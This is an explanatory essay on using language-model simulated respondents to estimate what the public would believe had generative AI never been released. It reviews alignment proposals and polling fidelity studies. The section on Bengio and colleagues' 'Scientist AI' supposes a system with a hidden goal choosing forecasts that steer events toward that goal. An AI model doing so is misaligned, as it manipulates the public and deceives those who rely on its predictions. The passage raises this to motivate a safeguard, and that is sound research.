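# Using simulated people to estimate what the public would think in a world without AI

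## What would it mean to poll a society that never had AI?

AI alignment means making AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve. Developers usually collect ratings of a system's answers, run surveys, and train the system toward what people say they prefer. This approach assumes that those preferences existed before the system did, which is doubtful because people form some of their values while using AI to draft letters, settle arguments and get advice. A survey taken today may therefore partly measure AI's effect on people, and a developer who aligns the next model with its results may be aligning it partly with values that earlier models shaped.

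Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe this loop with a small mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each user has values V, and their personal assistant keeps a running estimate M of those values. At every step the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values, so that M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t). The user in turn shifts by α(M − V), toward the assistant's estimate. Since M comes from the user's past, this pulls the user backward. The assistant in this model has no opinions of its own to promote, but it still makes people adapt more slowly when circumstances change. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. AI can thus affect opinion by keeping it from changing, which is easy to miss if one looks only for persuasion.

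Setting α to zero removes AI's influence on values from the model, so running it again shows what the simulated people would have come to value without AI. The same can't be done for the actual public, because nobody has the equations for how its values change.

### Two shares, one of them out of reach

The no-AI world is the society that would exist today if nobody had released generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or code on request) to the public from late 2022 on. For a survey question that people answer with "agree" or "disagree", Y1 is the share of adults who agree today, and Y0 is the share who would agree today in the no-AI world. AI's effect on the share who agree is Y1 − Y0. If 58% agree today and 50% would have agreed without AI, the effect is 8 percentage points.

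This is a net figure. If AI moved a tenth of adults into agreement and another tenth out of it, Y1 would equal Y0 and the effect would be zero, even though a fifth of the public had changed its mind. Each question also has its own pair of shares, so AI might change opinion on cheating in school but not on the death penalty.

Y1 is ordinary polling. Pew Research Center picks addresses at random from a list of US homes and writes to the people who live there, so nobody can volunteer. For *Americans Remain Critical of China* (2024), it surveyed 3,600 adults and weighted their answers by gender, race, education, party and other categories, counting people from under-represented groups more and people from over-represented groups less.

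Nobody can be polled to measure Y0, because everyone who could answer lives in the world with AI. An old survey, say from the autumn of 2022, is an imperfect substitute because opinion would have changed since then anyway, through elections, wars, prices and aging. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem on a smaller scale when estimating how far a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees in a feed, had shifted that user's preferences. They called a comparison with the user's initial preferences "very crude", because preferences also change without a recommender. They compared instead with "natural preference shifts", the changes that would have happened without the system, and approximated these with a recommender that picks items at random. Y0 applies the same idea to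 a whole society, but it can't be approximated in the same way. A company could show some of its users a random feed, but nobody can run a second society without AI.

People who have never used a chatbot are no better as a substitute. They are unlikely to be a random sample of the public, and AI still affects them through colleagues, relatives, teachers and the articles they read. Statisticians call this interference or spillover, and *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) lists social influence among its causes. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) examines the problem for policies that target particular places. These policies also affect untreated areas near the treated ones, so those areas cannot show what would have happened without the policy. When the effect is in the same direction in both, researchers underestimate it. Hardly anyone is beyond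 AI's influence, so comparing users with non-users would probably make its effect look smaller than it is.

That leaves estimation, and the method at issue here is to have a language model play the members of the missing society.

### Why a language model can play a respondent at all

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. This distribution is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Replacing "come" with "eat" reverses the order. To produce text, the program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end, and repeats.

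The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Training runs the model over existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Argyle and colleagues used, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on more than 45 terabytes of text. In much of that text, people give their opinions and mention who they are. A model that predicts well what follows "As a retired miner, I think" has in effect learned what retired miners tend to write, and silicon sampling depends on this learning.

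A model at this stage is called a base model, and it continues text in whatever voice the text began. Companies then train it further on example answers and human ratings. This post-training turns it into an assistant with a particular manner and values, which makes it more useful but can make it worse at impersonating people. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) note that developers fine-tune publicly available models to avoid controversial positions, and that these models are especially limited on marginalised groups and emotionally charged topics.

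Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a 2021 cutoff was trained on no text about ChatGPT or the events of 2023, while a model with a 2025 cutoff was trained on text about both.

### How to make a silicon sample

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces while playing respondents with given characteristics. Argyle and colleagues coined the term silicon sampling, and most later work uses their method with small changes.

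The researcher first chooses profiles for the simulated people. Argyle and colleagues copied theirs from real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and made one simulated person for each human one. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) needs only the population's totals. It draws race, gender, age and five other characteristics at random, in proportion to how common each value is among the survey's respondents. Drawing each characteristic separately loses the links between them, so some simulated people have combinations that almost no real person has. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) has a model write about 10,000 life stories, and the researcher then picks a set that matches the target population.

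Next the researcher turns each profile into a prompt, the text that the model is to continue. An invented example:

> I am a 52-year-old woman. I live in a small town in Ohio with my husband and our younger son. I finished high school and work as a receptionist at a dentist's. Politically, I am a moderate. A survey asks me whether I agree or disagree that a student who hands in an essay that somebody else helped to write has cheated. My answer is that I

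A base model will most likely continue the text with "agree" or "disagree". A post-trained assistant usually gets the same facts as an instruction. For example, *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a slide presentation by Gligorić, uses a prompt that presents the model as a participant in a dietary survey, with a demographic profile and a question about what it ate in the past 24 hours.

Researchers then either match the generated text to one of the answer options or read off the probabilities that the model gives to each option, as Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Too Open for Opinion?*. If the receptionist's prompt yields 0.7 for "agree" and 0.3 for "disagree", the researcher can keep those numbers, or have the model answer several times and count the answers. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) takes several simulated answers for each real respondent, with the temperature, which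 controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, set to 1.0.

Last, the researcher weights the answers to match the population. If B is a person's background and V is their answer, the share of the population giving each answer is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), where P(V | B) is the share of people with background B who give that answer and P(B) is the share of people with that background. A model's own P(B) is skewed because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public, so Argyle and colleagues replace it with the P(B) from a representative survey. For example, if 70% of simulated graduates and 50% of simulated non-graduates agree about the essay, and graduates make up 60% of the profiles, the raw result is 62%. If graduates are only 40% of the population, the weighted result is 58%. Weighting corrects only P(B), so if the model is wrong about how graduates would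 answer, the error remains.

For Y0, both factors should come from the no-AI world, so even choosing the profiles takes care. A person's age is the same in either world, but AI may already be part of the reason the receptionist calls herself a moderate in 2026 or still has her job. A profile that includes such facts brings AI's effect back into the estimate through the prompt.

A silicon sample contains no observed opinion, however carefully someone makes it. Rothschild and colleagues describe each answer as "a model-based approximation of what a person might say". They write of synthetic responses and avoid the word "sample", since nobody has been sampled. The distinction gets lost in practice. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses, based on a figure from the simulation company Aaru. According to *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026),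 Axios did not at first tell readers that the respondents were simulated.

### Digital twins and simulated societies

A digital twin simulates a particular person rather than a kind of person, like the Ohio receptionist. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes it as a language model combined with rich information about one individual, such as earlier survey answers or an interview transcript, to mimic that person. This detail is needed because people with the same profile differ a great deal. In Gligorić's dietary data, they eat very differently, and the models could not tell them apart. Pollsters use the term more loosely, and Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* applies it to simulated respondents in general. The strict sense matters for the no-AI world because a twin built from answers a person gave in 2021 starts from a real measurement that predates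 generative AI's release.

The simulated people don't interact in either method. A silicon sample of a thousand people is a thousand separate prompts. An agent-based social simulation puts the characters in contact and lets them change one another's views over time. The technique is older than language models. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) defines it as simulating how individual behaviour and local rules produce large-scale patterns. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which mild preferences about one's neighbours lead to segregated districts. Schelling's characters followed a fixed rule. In recent simulations, a language model decides what each character does, and *SocioVerse2* (2026) uses Schelling's model as a reference case to test whether the known pattern still appears.

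The methods can be built on one another. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (2025) treats the simulated individual as the foundation of a simulated society. But realistic individuals may not be enough. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that most such work assumes, without saying so, that sufficiently human-like characters will behave realistically as a crowd once placed in a network.

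### From today's public to the missing one

An ordinary silicon sample is meant to represent the public that wrote the model's training text. For a recent model, that public already has AI, so estimating Y0 takes four further steps.

1. **Remove AI from what the model knows.** Recent training data contain discussion of AI, text that AI wrote, and text by people whose views AI may have changed. Only the discussion is easy to recognise.

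2. **Carry opinion forward from late 2022.** Suppose the removal works perfectly. The result is a public that stops almost four years short of the present, and no one has written a line about those years as they would have gone without AI. Fintan Smith, co-founder of the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told Key that silicon sampling might fail to account for anything "novel". The whole stretch from 2022 to now is novel in this sense.

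3. **Let people influence one another.** The rule for this can decide the answer. Put two people on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, one at each end. In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the views around them, and with equal weights both arrive at 50. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's version of 1990 keeps everyone partly tied to their initial opinion. If that tie counts for half, the two settle at 25 and 75 and stay there. A survey question that counts only people above 60 as agreeing would put Y0 at zero under the first rule and at 50% under the second.

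4. **Check the result.** With ordinary silicon samples the check is to ask some real people. Gligorić's slides show how little this can take: compare the model's answers with those of, say, 100 humans, estimate the model's bias from the difference, and correct the average of 10,000 simulated answers by that amount. For Y0 there are no such hundred people to ask.

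## Who has proposed letting simulated people stand in for the public's values?

To align an AI system with the values of the no-AI world, a developer would have to simulate a public, remove AI's influence from what that public thinks, and train the system on the answers. None of the five proposals below does all three, though together they cover most of what a complete proposal would need. Two use simulated opinion as a target for an AI system, but the people they simulate live with AI. The other three deal with how values change, or with what would happen if a particular system had no influence, and don't poll a simulated public.

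### Citizens who deliberate on demand

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, set out the most detailed plan in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). He starts from questions that a chatbot can't avoid, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say when somebody asks about abortion. People who agree on every fact still disagree about these questions, and at present technology companies mostly settle them alone. Leike would rather leave them to something like a mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and decide. But a real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, and chatbots raise millions of such questions. He therefore proposes having a language model imitate the deliberation, in four steps.

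1. Paid workers pick out chatbot conversations that turn on disputed values, including borderline cases under the company's content policy.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions. Each first writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. They then study the question with the help of an AI assistant, discuss it with the others and explain their decision, and the developer records all of it.
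3. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the records together with the backgrounds, so that the model learns how a person with a given background would argue.
4. When a new question arrives, copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and a vote or a compromise turns the discussion into one answer.

The simulation produces a provisional verdict and a transcript that anyone can read. Leike imagines a button in ChatGPT that would let users challenge an answer by starting a simulated mini-public. If the verdict went against ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training. He wants a cheap approximation of democratic decisions but insists that people should still make the important ones themselves.

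This differs from an ordinary silicon sample in two ways. The model learns from people the developer recorded for this purpose, instead of relying on what it picked up from the internet. The simulated people also answer after a discussion, so the result depends partly on how the developer combines their views. If six of ten mildly favour a rule and four strongly oppose it, a majority vote adopts the rule. Under quadratic voting, casting n votes on a question takes n² credits from a fixed budget. If the six use one credit each and the four use nine each, the rule loses by 12 votes to 6. Leike suggests repeating each deliberation with different voting methods and participants to see whether the answer holds.

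Leike also considers how to tell whether the imitation is good. The usual training measure is how well the model predicts the recorded text, but this mostly reflects choice of words. Participants could also rate how well the model represents them. Checking whether simulated and real mini-publics reach the same decisions comes closest to the goal, but it is the most expensive option. Leike wants developers to keep checking some results this way, which works only if the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the same deliberation.

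This is a serious obstacle for the no-AI world. Leike counts it as an advantage that his process could represent groups with no members, and the public of the no-AI world is such a group, but his own check can't be applied to it. The recordings are a problem too, because participants form their opinions with an AI assistant at hand, and any influence it has on them enters the training data. Leike would also make new recordings as society's moral views change, and these would include any changes AI had caused in the meantime. His design fits his aim, which is to represent people as they are now.

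His long-term goal does involve a counterfactual. In the post's subtitle, he describes building towards "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", an older idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky explains in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that an AI would do roughly what people living today would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree. Unlike these improved people, those in the no-AI world are the same sort of people as today in different surroundings, and may be just as prejudiced or ill-informed. There is therefore no reason to expect an estimate of Y0 to be wiser than a current poll. Its only advantage is that AI did not help to produce the opinions in it.

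Other researchers have taken up parts of the plan. Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, investigate training language agents to each represent one person in a group decision. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) proposes simulated deliberations for training facilitators and for quick policy advice, "to support rather than replace human judgment". *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions.

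### From a simulated vote to a trained model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the votes of a simulated citizen assembly rather than on recordings of real people.

The researchers first measure the preferences that language models already have by making a model choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They report that the models cluster tightly in their political preferences and value lives in some countries above lives in others. They consider a citizen assembly a more defensible source of preferences, so they simulate one with prompts.

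For each question they drew ten profiles from US census data, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state, and assigned each a political party in line with the figures for that state. One post-trained model from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played all ten members. The members could see one another's profiles except for party, income and marital status. In each of the discussion's two turns, one randomly chosen member contributed one to three sentences, so at least eight of the ten said nothing before the vote.

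If seven members then chose outcome A and three chose B, the target p for that question was 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to minimise

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. This quantity is smallest when P(A) equals p, so the model learns how divided the assembly was as well as which side won. A second term in the training objective kept the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. They trained on 12,745 questions and held back 3,187 for testing.

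In the paper's first version, the small model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 41.7% of the test questions before training and 79.6% afterwards. In the later version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues report 73.2% before training and 90.6% after. That version describes the assembly as a "preference collection phase", whereas the first version had a discussion. In both versions, training also moved the model away from the political cluster where most language models fall.

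All of these percentages measure agreement with a simulation. Mazeika and colleagues used no human subjects, so nobody knows how ten real Americans with those profiles would have voted. The evidence on political bias has the same weakness. It places the models on a map next to well-known US politicians, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated the politicians too. If that model misrepresents what Americans think, the assembly and the map may both contain the error, and the results would look just as good.

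More simply, the assembly fails as a source of Y0 because the simulator's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and the prompts don't tell the members to leave AI out. The experiment does show that training can give a model the preferences of a simulated public, whichever public that is. Getting a trustworthy estimate of opinion in the no-AI world is the harder problem, but a developer who had one, say that 50% would agree, could set p to 0.5 and use the same procedure.

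### Values that move, and systems that move them

*ProgressGym* (2024) deals with values over a much longer period. It addresses value lock-in, particularly the risk that an AI helps preserve the moral errors of its time. An assistant that had learned the accepted opinions of 1700 might well have defended slavery to its users. *ProgressGym* proposes that AI systems learn how moral views change, and provides nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models of past periods for this purpose.

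*ProgressGym* sets three tasks. In PG-Follow, a system has to keep up with values as they change, and in PG-Predict, it has to anticipate the next change. PG-Coevolve concerns the loop in which AI and human values change each other. As a first attempt at these tasks, the paper offers "lifelong" methods, which keep learning as values change, and "extrapolative" methods, which project those changes forward.

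Even a time-bounded model, one trained only on text from before a chosen date, would leave open how views would have changed between late 2022 and the present. Extrapolation could be used to estimate that change, for example by taking the trend in views on the death penalty up to 2022 and extending it by four years. But a trend that shows up over centuries may be a poor guide to four particular years, in which a single crime or election can move opinion more than the trend does. *ProgressGym* is also about moral progress, and an estimate of the no-AI world has to allow for the possibility that people's views would have got worse.

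PG-Coevolve most closely addresses the worry about AI and opinion, but it manages the feedback loop from now on and doesn't estimate the effects the loop has already had. The closest technical precedent for estimating those effects is Carroll and colleagues' work on recommender systems. Their method for estimating natural preference shifts is worth following step by step.

Carroll and colleagues describe each item in a feed by a list of numbers x, which might stand for how much politics and how much sport it contains. The user's preferences at time t are a list u of the same length. The item's value to the user is x · u, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. What the user sees and picks can change u. Nobody can observe u directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how people choose, given their preferences. They then train a neural network on past data to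 infer preferences that, under this rule, make the users' actual choices likely.

The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has deployed. It estimates a user's current preferences from their history, the new recommender offers some items, and the simulated user picks one. That pick is added to the history, and the process repeats. Each simulated user is in effect a digital twin that continues a real person's record under different conditions.

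To measure how far a recommender π moves someone, Carroll and colleagues use the distance

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(π) − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ].

Here xₜ is the item that the user picks under π at time t, uₜ(π) is the user's preferences at that time, and uₜ(safe) is what the same user would have preferred in the comparison case, such as after natural shifts. E is the average over the possible choices, and Σ adds up the time steps. For example, if a user picks a purely political item, x = (1, 0), and their preferences are (0.9, 0.1) with the recommender but would have been (0.4, 0.6) without it, this step adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the distance. A large D means that users value what they pick much more than they would have without the recommender. The formula misses that this user has also lost most of their interest in sport, because they did not pick any sport.

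A designer can use D as a warning sign, or as a penalty when training a recommender. In Carroll and colleagues' tests, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove everyone's preferences to the same point. It scored 35% worse on their measure than a recommender that pursued only immediate engagement, which in turn scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

The users in these tests were programs that followed a rule from earlier research, so the network's estimates could be compared with the truth. They were almost as good as estimates from the rule itself. Carroll and colleagues expect the method to work better on real data if the data come from many different recommenders, since the network can then learn how preferences develop under each. Data on the public since 2022 lack this kind of variety, because they all come from a world with AI.

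Carroll and colleagues admit that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes fall on harmless changes. A developer who penalised every departure from Y0 would also penalise cases where people changed their minds because a chatbot corrected a false belief. Knowing Y0 would let the developer measure how much AI had changed people's views, but somebody would still have to make a value judgement about which changes were bad.

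Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a similar counterfactual for a different purpose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities but pursues no goals of its own. They warn that because predictions can influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, a system with a hidden goal could choose forecasts that advance that goal. As a safeguard, the Scientist AI can make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or does not affect anything.

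A system could be asked what share of the public will agree with some statement about values next year if nobody ever sees its answers. The estimate would leave out that system's influence from now on, but it would still include the influence of every other AI system and everything AI has changed since 2022. Removing all of that is a much larger change. Recent text mentions AI in connection with schools, jobs, elections and the stock market, so supposing that AI never spread contradicts much of what the system learned in training. The system would have to infer what else would be different.

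### How the five compare

| Proposal | Whose values | Under what counterfactual | Part played by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Today's public | A mini-public considers the question | They deliberate for the training data and check some results |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Americans, as a language model plays them | A citizen assembly votes on the question | None, apart from census and party statistics |
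| *ProgressGym* | Past societies, projected forward | Moral change continues | They wrote the historical texts |
| Carroll and colleagues | Individual users of a recommender | Another recommender, or a random one, picks the items | The method needs real users' choices, but the tests used simulated users |
| Bengio and colleagues | Nobody's in particular, since the system predicts events of any kind | The predicting system does not exist or has no influence | None in the prediction itself |

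A complete proposal could combine Leike's simulated public, the comparison with an uninfluenced case from Carroll and colleagues, and the final training from Mazeika and colleagues. It would have trouble using real people as Leike does, both to record deliberations for training and to check the simulated verdicts. Older transcripts might partly replace the new recordings. Leike notes that several countries have already tried deliberative democracy on important policy questions, and transcripts from before late 2022 would show people reasoning together without generative AI, although they were discussing the questions of their own time. There is no similar replacement for checking the verdicts against a living mini-public.

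## How closely do simulated respondents match real ones?

Researchers have often compared simulated publics with real present-day ones. The no-AI world is harder to simulate, so estimates of Y0 will probably have larger errors than those they found.

### Four measures of fidelity

A simulation can look good on one measure and poor on another. In January 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults when abortion should be legal. It also had two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, answer as the same people. The percentages come from Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026):

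| | Always legal | Usually legal | Usually illegal | Always illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23 | 37 | 28 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 49 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 | 32 | 49 | 4 |

The simplest measure of error is the gap between the overall simulated and real percentages. Among real adults, 60% want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. The simulated share is 62% with Opus, an error of 2 points, and 48% with GPT-5.1, an error of 12 points.

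Researchers can also compare the whole distribution of answers. A common way is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ is the real share choosing option k and qₖ is the simulated share. This is the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option to reproduce the real result. For Opus it is ½ (10 + 12 + 9 + 11) = 21 points, and for GPT-5.1 it is ½ (7 + 5 + 21 + 7) = 20. Opus was much closer on the overall split but no better on the distribution, because it put too few people at both ends of the scale and too many in the middle. Someone who knew nothing about Americans and gave each option 25% would have been only 15.5 points off, and would have beaten both models.

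Pollsters often report the average error per option instead, which is 10.5 points for Opus here. With K options, this average equals 2 × TVD / K. An average error of 12 points means that 12% of the answers are on the wrong option if there are two options, but 24% if there are four. So averages from studies with different questions are only roughly comparable.

Another measure is how closely simulated respondents reproduce the differences between groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 88% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans find it acceptable for people to film immigration officers, a gap of 28 points. The simulated figures were both more than 10 points too high, at 99% and 72%, but the gap between them was 27 points, close to the real one. On whether officers may cover their faces at work, the real gap was 56 points and the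 simulated gap was only 34.

Finally, one can compare each digital twin's answers with those of the real person. Suppose Ann agrees with a statement and Bob disagrees, but their twins do the opposite. The simulation correctly puts agreement at 50%, but both twins are wrong. Accuracy here is the proportion of individual answers that the simulation gets right. It means little without a comparison, since on a question where 90% of people agree, guessing "agree" every time is 90% accurate.

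Although Y0 is an average share, the other three measures matter as well as the accuracy of averages. A simulation can get an average right because its errors in different groups happen to cancel out. Those errors may not cancel in another society, where the groups may differ in size or think differently.

### Good averages, unreliable relationships

Early results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate people completing a sentence about how they had voted for president, and the simulated vote shares came close to the real ones. They also compared how strongly pairs of answers were related in the simulated and real data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one). But Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that Argyle and colleagues did not check whether each simulated person matched the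 real person it was based on.

Two later papers were less favourable. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared models' answers with those of different parts of the public. According to Ku and colleagues' summary, the models' answers cluster around the views of younger, liberal people in rich Western democracies. A simulated respondent's profile has to move the model away from these views, and a profile with little detail may not move it far enough.

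*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) compared regression coefficients from simulated and human answers. Each coefficient estimates the direction and size of the relationship between an answer and one characteristic, such as age or education, when the other characteristics stay the same. According to *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025), 48% of the coefficients from simulated answers diverged substantially from those in the human data, with 32% changing direction. Anyone using such data to study why people hold a view could get the explanation backwards. This is a serious problem for estimating opinion in a world without AI, where people would have had somewhat different jobs, schooling and news since 2022. A model with the wrong relationships would predict the wrong opinions from those differences, even if its averages for today were perfect.

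Language models have done better at predicting the results of experiments. Ku and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and colleagues in which effects simulated with GPT-4 had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects in 70 pre-registered experiments. This means the model ranked the effects well, but its estimates of their size could still be wrong, because a model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation.

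The best-known result for individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues, who published *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* in 2024. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person, with the interview as its source. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these agents reached 85% "normalised accuracy". This is

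normalised accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the agent gets right) ÷ (share that the person repeats when asked again).

People don't always give the same answer twice, so normalised accuracy divides the agent's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. If a participant repeats 80% of their answers in a second survey and the agent gets 68% right, the normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%. This scaling is reasonable, because a simulation shouldn't have to predict a person's answers better than their own earlier answers do. But readers can easily mistake 85% for the share of answers the agent got right, which is lower. The figure also doesn't show how much of that accuracy someone could get without the interviews, by always guessing the most common answer.

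### A test with three national surveys

The most thorough recent test is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026. It repeated three surveys of the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of randomly selected adults, using digital twins of panel members. The surveys covered 6,700 people in January 2026, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April.

Pew Research Center gave the model, Claude Opus 4.6, a detailed profile of each person. The profile included income, religious attendance, county of residence, how the person had voted in 2022 and 2024, and 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political values, such as whether most people can be trusted. GPT-5.1 then wrote a short commentary on each profile, from the viewpoint of a social scientist, to explain what the facts implied about the person. The simulated respondents answered one question at a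 time, in the same order as their human counterparts, and their earlier answers stayed in the prompt so that they could be consistent.

Pew Research Center found an average error of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, and an error of more than 15 points on about 28% of them. If researchers had instead surveyed several thousand other randomly chosen adults, the results would typically have differed by a point or two. A 12-point error in Y0 could hide an effect of AI as large as the 8-point one in the example at the start, or make it appear reversed.

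The simulation was less accurate for some groups than for the public as a whole. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports average errors of 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults. The simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

Twelve points may not be the limit of what simulation can do. Pew Research Center acknowledges that asking a model directly what percentage of the public would give each answer is generally more accurate than using twins. It chose twins because they show where a simulation goes wrong and because their answers can be broken down by group. Pew is also not a neutral party, since it earns its reputation by interviewing people, although it describes its method in detail and chose a strong model.

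The long profiles would be a problem when simulating a world without AI. One of the 71 extra answers is about whether more use of AI in daily life is good or bad for society. A researcher who left out every answer that AI may have affected would have less information than Pew used for its twins.

### A different model gives a different public

Pew reran the January survey with GPT-5.1 instead of Opus, using the same profiles. The average error rose modestly, from 11.4 to 13.3 points. But the two models were mostly accurate on different questions, and their answers gave different pictures of public opinion.

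Pew Research Center reports that 100% of the Americans simulated by GPT-5.1 were dissatisfied with the way things were going. The real figure was 69%, and Opus gave 70%. GPT-5.1 was closer on whether most big issues facing the country have clear solutions. It gave 57%, compared with 56% of real adults, while Opus gave 25%. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 65% strongly approved of him, but Opus gave 46% and GPT-5.1 gave 88%. The models' results also differed on whether most Republicans liked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In reality 74% did. Opus put this at 85%, while GPT-5.1 had 63% of them viewing him unfavourably.

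For today's public, a poll can show which model is right on each question. A researcher estimating Y0 has no such poll, and would have no good reason to choose between 25% from one model and 57% from the other. Averaging them would give 41%, which in this case would have been wrong by 15 points. Choosing the model that did better overall would not have helped, because that was Opus, which got this question badly wrong.

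### Better results with more human data

Simulations do better when researchers give them recent facts about the people they simulate. Ku and colleagues tested this with a survey from Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three language models a person's demographic details and 28 of their answers, and had each model predict 14 others on related topics. Some of the 14 covered topics that rarely appear in American surveys, such as whether Taiwan should become independent or unify with China. The best model, Qwen3.5, got 52.1% of the answers exactly right without seeing examples of other respondents' complete answers (a "zero-shot" test).

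Always choosing the most common answer would have got 46.6% right, so the model did 5.5 percentage points better. A random forest, an older statistical method that learns from examples, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 respondents. A simpler statistical model that used only demographic details reached 47.0%, barely above the baseline of choosing the most common answer. Almost all the useful information was in the person's other answers, which is a bad sign for silicon samples that use only details such as age, gender and education.

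The prompts also contained the real distribution of answers for the whole population. This is a fair way to test whether a model can tell individuals apart. But a researcher estimating Y0 would not have that distribution, because it is what they are trying to find.

The most favourable recent result for groups comes from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026). Imam trained a language model on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 countries. Each distribution shows how one group, such as women under 30 in a particular country, answered one question. The model starts from the national result and predicts how a group's answers differ from it. On recent opinion surveys, it got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model. The average total variation distance (TVD) was about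 6 points, which means about 6% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution.

Imam also tested two newer general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, with the same input. They were about as accurate on these surveys and more accurate on questions whose wording had not appeared in the training data. These good results suggest that language models have learned something about how groups differ. Their errors look small next to Pew's partly because the input included the correct national figure, which was already close to the groups' figures. On one set of 278 new questions, using the national figure for every group gave a TVD of 5.6 points, and Imam's model reduced this to 4.5. On surveys from after the release of the model he started with, his model was less accurate than assuming that each group still differed from the nation as it had last time. Imam founded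 the company that sells the model and hasn't released the training data, so others can't fully check the results.

Verasight sells surveys of human panels and would lose business if digital twins worked. It ran four experiments to try to find a version that did. In the first, GPT-4o-mini answered as 1,500 real respondents, based on their demographic details and party. Its estimate of Trump's approval was about four points off, but it wrongly predicted approval for roughly a fifth of the people who disapproved of him. On a question about housing rules, it was wrong about which side was more popular. The second experiment used a newer model and added people's voting records and their view of tariffs, which helped on some questions and hurt on others.

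For the fourth experiment, Verasight built the strongest simulation it could. It drew 1,000 people from census data, gave them political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 of its own interviews, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each person was to give each answer. The average error across 16 questions was 6.6 points, but it was only 2.1 points for Trump's approval and 1.8 points for which party people wanted to vote for in Congress. To estimate the error of a real poll of that size, Verasight repeatedly drew 1,000 people from its human data and compared their answers with the full result. The simulation's errors on Trump's approval and the congressional vote were almost as small as the errors of these human samples.

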